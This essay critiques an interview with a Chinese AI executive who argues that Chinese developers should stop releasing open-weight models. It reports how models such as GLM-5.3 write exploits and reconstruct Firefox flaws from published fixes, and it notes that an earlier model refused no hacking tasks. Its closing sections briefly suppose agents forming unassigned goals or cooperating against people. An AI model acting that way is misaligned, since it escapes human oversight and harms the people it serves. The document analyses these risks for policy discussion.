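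Other Chinese AI leaders have been more cautious. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) summarised a January discussion in which they put China's chance of leading in AI at no more than 20 per cent. Wang could accept that estimate and keep his forecast, because he doesn't think the technical leader usually wins the market.

He concedes that trust is a weakness for Chinese companies. People who hand an agent their savings and the family's credit cards can't accept any chance of theft. Customers abroad know American and European companies better, and politics makes their trust even harder to win. This is a more serious problem for his forecast than he acknowledges. In the Shenzhen speech he said the future belonged to agents that win their users' trust, so the Chinese disadvantage is greatest in the very market where he expects China to win. An agent that watches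 everything a customer does on a phone requires much more trust than a cheap foreign model used to draft an email.

Wang also admits that Chinese companies are weak at building brands. He pointed to the clothing company Lululemon, which can charge $100 for yoga wear because Western customers know the name, while a cheaper Chinese copy doesn't sell. He answers that China produces so many competitors that the one that survives will probably be the best at building a brand. That may be true for yoga clothes, but the survivor of a price war in China could just as well be the company with the lowest costs or the richest backers.

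Zhu puts more faith in low costs. He said American companies are good at expensive experiments, and that Chinese ones can catch up in two or three months for 1 or 2 per cent of the money, which he considers a very clear advantage in the long run. Wang also lists price as China's main strength abroad, but he doesn't think a business can last by following others and undercutting them. Zhu's own warning about Anthropic supports Wang's view, because if customers can leave an American model overnight for a cheaper Chinese one, they can leave the Chinese one just as quickly when somebody undercuts it.

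## The case for closing Chinese AI models, and the place left for people

Wang thinks Chinese companies should get out of the price war by no longer giving their models away. In the DoNews interview, Vivi asked him why, and he gave a security argument and a commercial one.

On security, Wang said almost everyone regards Mythos as a nuclear bomb, because most of today's websites and software can't withstand it. He predicted that Chinese open-weight models would reach that level within a year at most. Everyone would then have the same capability, and a few people would certainly use it for crime. He said the conflict between China and the United States would get worse and China would be blamed. He did not object to open source in general, only to making very powerful systems available to anyone.

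The commercial argument is that open release earns China very little. A small operator abroad can install DeepSeek or Kimi and sell access to it in the United States. The money goes to Nvidia, which makes the chips, and to platforms like OpenRouter, which connect customers to many companies' models.

So he wants Chinese developers to close their models voluntarily, as a responsible nuclear state keeps its weapons to itself. They could then raise their prices from a tenth of what American companies charge to 70%. Small developers would drop out, and the government could keep the ten best, set a common price for them and let them compete on quality.

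### The one-year forecast

Wang's timing was, if anything, too cautious. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Beijing developer Z.ai, told Elon Musk that China would have a model on par with Mythos by the end of the year. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and let anyone download the weights two weeks later, about six weeks before the interview appeared.

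EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56. On another 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 per cent of trials and Mythos in 6 per cent. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may benefit if people think open Chinese models are dangerous, but other testers also found a small gap.

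Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in October that GLM-5.3 was level in hacking ability with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight models*). Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August, those models date from January or February. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, so on this measure GLM-5.3 may still have fallen short of it. The American standards institute NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, roughly level with closed models from the time of the Mythos announcement. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put slightly older Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

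If models become dangerous at Mythos's level, Wang's plan probably came too late to keep Chinese open models well below it. The plan could still apply to stronger models.

### How much like a bomb?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It found that Mythos's improvement at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, was real and about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because although reported flaws rose sharply after Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations, those organisations were also spending much more on the search.

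People who work in security were calmer than Wang. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but said that what people knew about its use in the field didn't justify the reaction. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that such models still needed people to direct them and check their results. Both articles date from May, and models have improved since, so the articles are better evidence that Wang exaggerated what Mythos could do than that he is wrong about its successors.

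In one respect, releasing a model is worse than passing on a bomb. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and which inspectors can count, but anyone can easily copy a model's files. Once people have downloaded them, neither the developer nor the Chinese government can get them back, and the developer can't enforce safeguards on the copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. Wang's prediction that a few people will misuse such models is therefore easy to believe.

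But an attack on software, unlike a nuclear bomb, stops working once the owner fixes the flaw, and the model used in the attack can also help the owner find that flaw first. According to Quartz (2026), officials in Beijing feared that someone would turn Mythos on Chinese systems, and Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, wanted China to build something comparable. A closed Chinese model would protect the organisations its owner chose to serve, while an open one could also help a small company or a hospital that nobody had thought of.

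Attackers may still gain more from it at first. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update, so attackers can work out the flaws from the fixes. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases and produced working attacks for about $1,000 each. At that price, the cost of hardware is also a weaker safeguard. As Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, the best open models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity, but criminals can rent computing power by the hour.

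Wang's policy could make sense even if a model isn't like a bomb, as long as releasing it helps attackers more than defenders for long enough to do serious damage. In that case, a delay might prevent much of the harm. The developer could give a new model to defenders first, as Anthropic did, and publish the weights some months later. Several of the ChinaTalk writers thought in July that Beijing would probably choose some form of staged release. A staged release would also fit Wang's remark to Vivi that technology eventually reaches everyone.

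### Blame and money

Wang is probably right that China would take the blame for a serious attack carried out with a Chinese model. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) described American alarm as close to panic in August, and mentioned reports that the Trump administration had considered banning Chinese models outright. But this reaction suggests that closing the models wouldn't end the hostility, since they would still compete with American ones. American companies could also still complain about distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), which Wang said Chinese developers use to catch up.

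A closed model would even tie its owner more closely to a crime, because the owner's computers would run the model during the attack. Z.ai would have a chance to notice a thief using its own service and cut off the account, but it may never know if the thief runs a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3.

The commercial argument depends on how many customers would stay after a price increase. Suppose a developer sells 100 units at a price of 1. If it raises the price to 7, its revenue grows as long as it keeps more than one-seventh of its volume, or about 14 units. It would also need fewer chips to serve the smaller volume, so its profit could rise even if its revenue fell a little.

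That test is harder than it sounds, because the customers have alternatives. Someone who pays 1 for a model half a year behind may not pay 7 for it when the newest American model costs 10. The models Chinese companies have already released will also stay available at today's low prices, whatever the companies decide about new ones.

Wang's revenue target is harder to reach. He said Chinese companies earned less than a tenth of overseas revenue and could earn a third or a half with less usage than now. If the only sellers were Chinese companies charging 7 and American companies charging 10, the Chinese companies would need about 42 per cent of all usage to earn a third of the revenue, and 59 per cent to earn half. They would have to win that share of usage after giving up most of the price advantage he considers their main strength abroad.

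Wang also counts as lost some money that Chinese companies couldn't have earned. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Open weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away. The shortage does support part of Wang's case, since a company that can't meet demand has good reason to raise its price.

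Companies may close their models, as Wang favors, for their own reasons. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that developers were trying various ways to make money from open models, but it considered the long-term viability of these approaches uncertain. ChinaTalk noted that some Chinese developers had already begun closing models to earn more.

### Ten companies at one price

The security argument holds only if every capable developer takes part. If nine companies close their models and the tenth keeps releasing its own, criminals will download the tenth company's model. That company would also gain foreign users who want to run a model themselves. The common price has a similar weakness, because any company that can cover its costs at a price of 6 will be tempted to undercut the others. The government could punish Chinese companies that didn't take part, but it couldn't stop a foreign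 developer from releasing an equally strong model.

The plan also fits badly with Wang's other ideas. In the second part of the interview, he said that China's future in robotics probably looked like Huaqiangbei, the Shenzhen electronics market, where small companies can easily find a technical solution and concentrate on what customers need. Free models give small software companies the same advantage. Wang also believes that fierce competition at home prepares Chinese companies to win abroad. If he is right, a common price would remove much of that preparation.

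### The case for openness and Beijing's response

Webster gives the fullest account of what China gains from open release, though he is explaining Beijing's reasoning rather than recommending a policy. DeepSeek's release in January 2025 showed that China was not as far behind as most people had thought. Alibaba's open Qwen models put Chinese technology into workplaces around the world, and their users may later buy Chinese cloud services. Open releases also bring start-ups attention, which helps them attract investors and staff. Cheap open models threaten the high prices of American companies while Washington is restricting China's access to chips.

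Much of this benefit goes to China rather than to the developer, so it doesn't appear in the revenue Wang wants to raise. *Two Loops*, a 2026 paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that China's open AI strategy strengthens the country's industry. Wang ought to be sympathetic to this argument, since under his theory of modular innovation, Chinese manufacturers profit from other people's inventions.

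The scholar Zheng Yongnian said in an August speech that closed, expensive American AI mainly suits rich economies, while cheap, open Chinese AI is better for the Global South. Wang also counts Asia, Africa and Latin America among the main markets for future Chinese AI giants, and a sevenfold price rise would hurt most there.

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu (智谱), also disagrees with Wang about security. In 彭, 宁 and colleagues' *30位企业家致WAIC:对中国AI大发展期待些什么* (2026), a July collection of executives' comments, the company said that real security comes from openness, but it didn't explain how openness would stop a criminal who had downloaded a model.

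Chinese officials have considered stricter rules. Quartz reported that in May legal scholars proposed keeping the most powerful systems inside China or not releasing them. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that in July the Commerce Ministry talked with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the best models, including open ones.

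The draft rules that followed were milder. On 16 October, four days after the interview first appeared, the Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson justified this much as Wang had, saying that non-state groups might obtain tools for attacking critical systems. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology that helps find software flaws. But companies releasing restricted AI technology as open source would get a licence almost automatically, and already open technology would be exempt.

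Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, cited an account linked to CCTV for the thresholds. The rules would cover large models with more than 2 trillion parameters, more than 10^26 training operations, or abilities among the world's top ten. They would apply to a successor as large as Kimi K3. The same account said DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad.

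Beijing seems to share Wang's fear of misuse but to prefer controlling hacking tools and leaving general models mostly open. That distinction may be hard to maintain, because a general model can also turn out to be a hacking tool. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's hacking ability advanced faster than expected late in its training. If that happens again, officials could make the licences less automatic without needing Wang's group of ten.

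### Everyone a Liu Bang

Wang is more hopeful about AI's effect on ordinary people. He thinks it will take over repetitive work that people should never have had to do. In the second part of the interview, he said people are good at coming up with original ideas, connecting warmly with others and handling complicated affairs as a whole.

Jobs that are supposed to need human warmth may be less secure than Wang suggests. He also expects the core of future AI to be "cultural AI" (文化AI), which would understand people as a good waiter understands a customer. If it works, employers could use it for some of these jobs.

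The effect on jobs also depends on what employers do with the time AI saves. In Wang's example, a robot arm takes over four of a worker's five tasks, and the worker has a much easier day. But an employer with five such workers could instead have one of them do the remaining task for all five and dismiss the other four, who would gain little from being spared repetitive work.

Wang's model for the future worker is Liu Bang, who founded the Han dynasty in 202 BCE. Liu Bang left strategy to Zhang Liang, supplies to Xiao He and fighting to Han Xin, each of whom was better at the job than he was. His rival Xiang Yu won nearly every battle but was ruined by a single defeat. Wang says Liu Bang kept gaining power despite his own defeats because he knew that he wanted the whole realm. Wang thinks specialised AI will give everyone the equivalent of Liu Bang's three helpers, while people supply information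 that AI lacks, such as their interests and goals, and make the final decision.

The Han historian Sima Qian's account is less reassuring than Wang's version. Han Xin conquered the state of Qi, then asked to become its acting king while Liu Bang was in serious trouble elsewhere. Liu Bang was furious, but Zhang Liang and another adviser quietly persuaded him to agree because he was too weak to refuse. Liu Bang later took away Han Xin's power, and his empress had the general killed. So part of Liu Bang's problem was that an abler subordinate had his own ambitions, and he relied on other advisers to manage it.

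Wang wants people to rely on AI even more. The theme of his year-end talk is the third part of each person, which he calls the "intelligent person" (智能人) and which involves AI in every decision. His team is working on "cognitive enhancement", which would make AI an unavoidable step in a person's thinking so that strong emotion can't shut out reason.

Someone who lives this way could still be in charge. An investor might require an AI review before selling shares in a panic. The investor chose the rule, can read the reasons and can overrule the advice. It's different if agents choose the news, analyse it and propose a conclusion, because they would then settle most of the decision before the investor approves it. After a few years of that, the investor may not know enough to notice what the agents left out.

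Some of Wang's examples are closer to the second case. He imagines up to ten AI copies of himself following different lines of thought while he listens only to their final reports. He also recalls getting goosebumps when ChatGPT told him that everyone now had "civilisation-level" cognitive ability. Anyone who means to direct AI should be suspicious of a compliment like that. Wang's advice to use AI as deeply as possible would be safer if he also told people to practise making some decisions without it.

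### One god and a pile of ants

Xiaguangshe opens its introduction to the interview with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and suggests that the spread of Mythos-level ability may be the real "Frankenstein moment" (弗兰肯斯坦时刻). Wang doesn't use the phrase, and it doesn't fit his argument very well, because Frankenstein's creature acts for itself and Wang says very little about AI that pursues its own aims. In his scenario, criminals use a powerful tool and China gets the blame, and separately the stock market crashes.

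Wang dismisses the fear of a future with "one god and a pile of ants" (一个上帝和一堆蝼蚁). He expects agents everywhere, each with its own continuous memory, which he calls the robot's soul. If a robot with a broken front wheel is scrapped and its memory is moved to a new body, the robot will still believe the wheel is broken until it has tried the new one a few times. He thinks such differences will make the world richer.

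If many independent agents have different owners and aims, it will be harder for any one of them to take control, and some may expose or resist the others. But Wang also expects robots to share their software, with one large model behind the different bodies. Agents that share a model may also share its faults, even if their memories differ. The trading programs in his account of the 2029 crash have much the same problem.

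Even real variety wouldn't necessarily protect people. Many gods could still treat everyone else as ants, and agents with different aims might cooperate at people's expense. Wang wonders whether hundreds of millions of agents might develop a civilisation, with their own Buddha and Socrates. Agents capable of that could presumably also form goals that nobody gave them, and he doesn't say how people would stay in charge if they did.

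The Chinese government worries about this more openly than he does. Webster points out that Xi Jinping encouraged open source in his July speech but also called for better safeguards against loss of control. That phrase can cover more than an AI acting on its own, but when the Commerce Ministry explained the export rules in October, it said more plainly that one purpose was to keep AI under human control.
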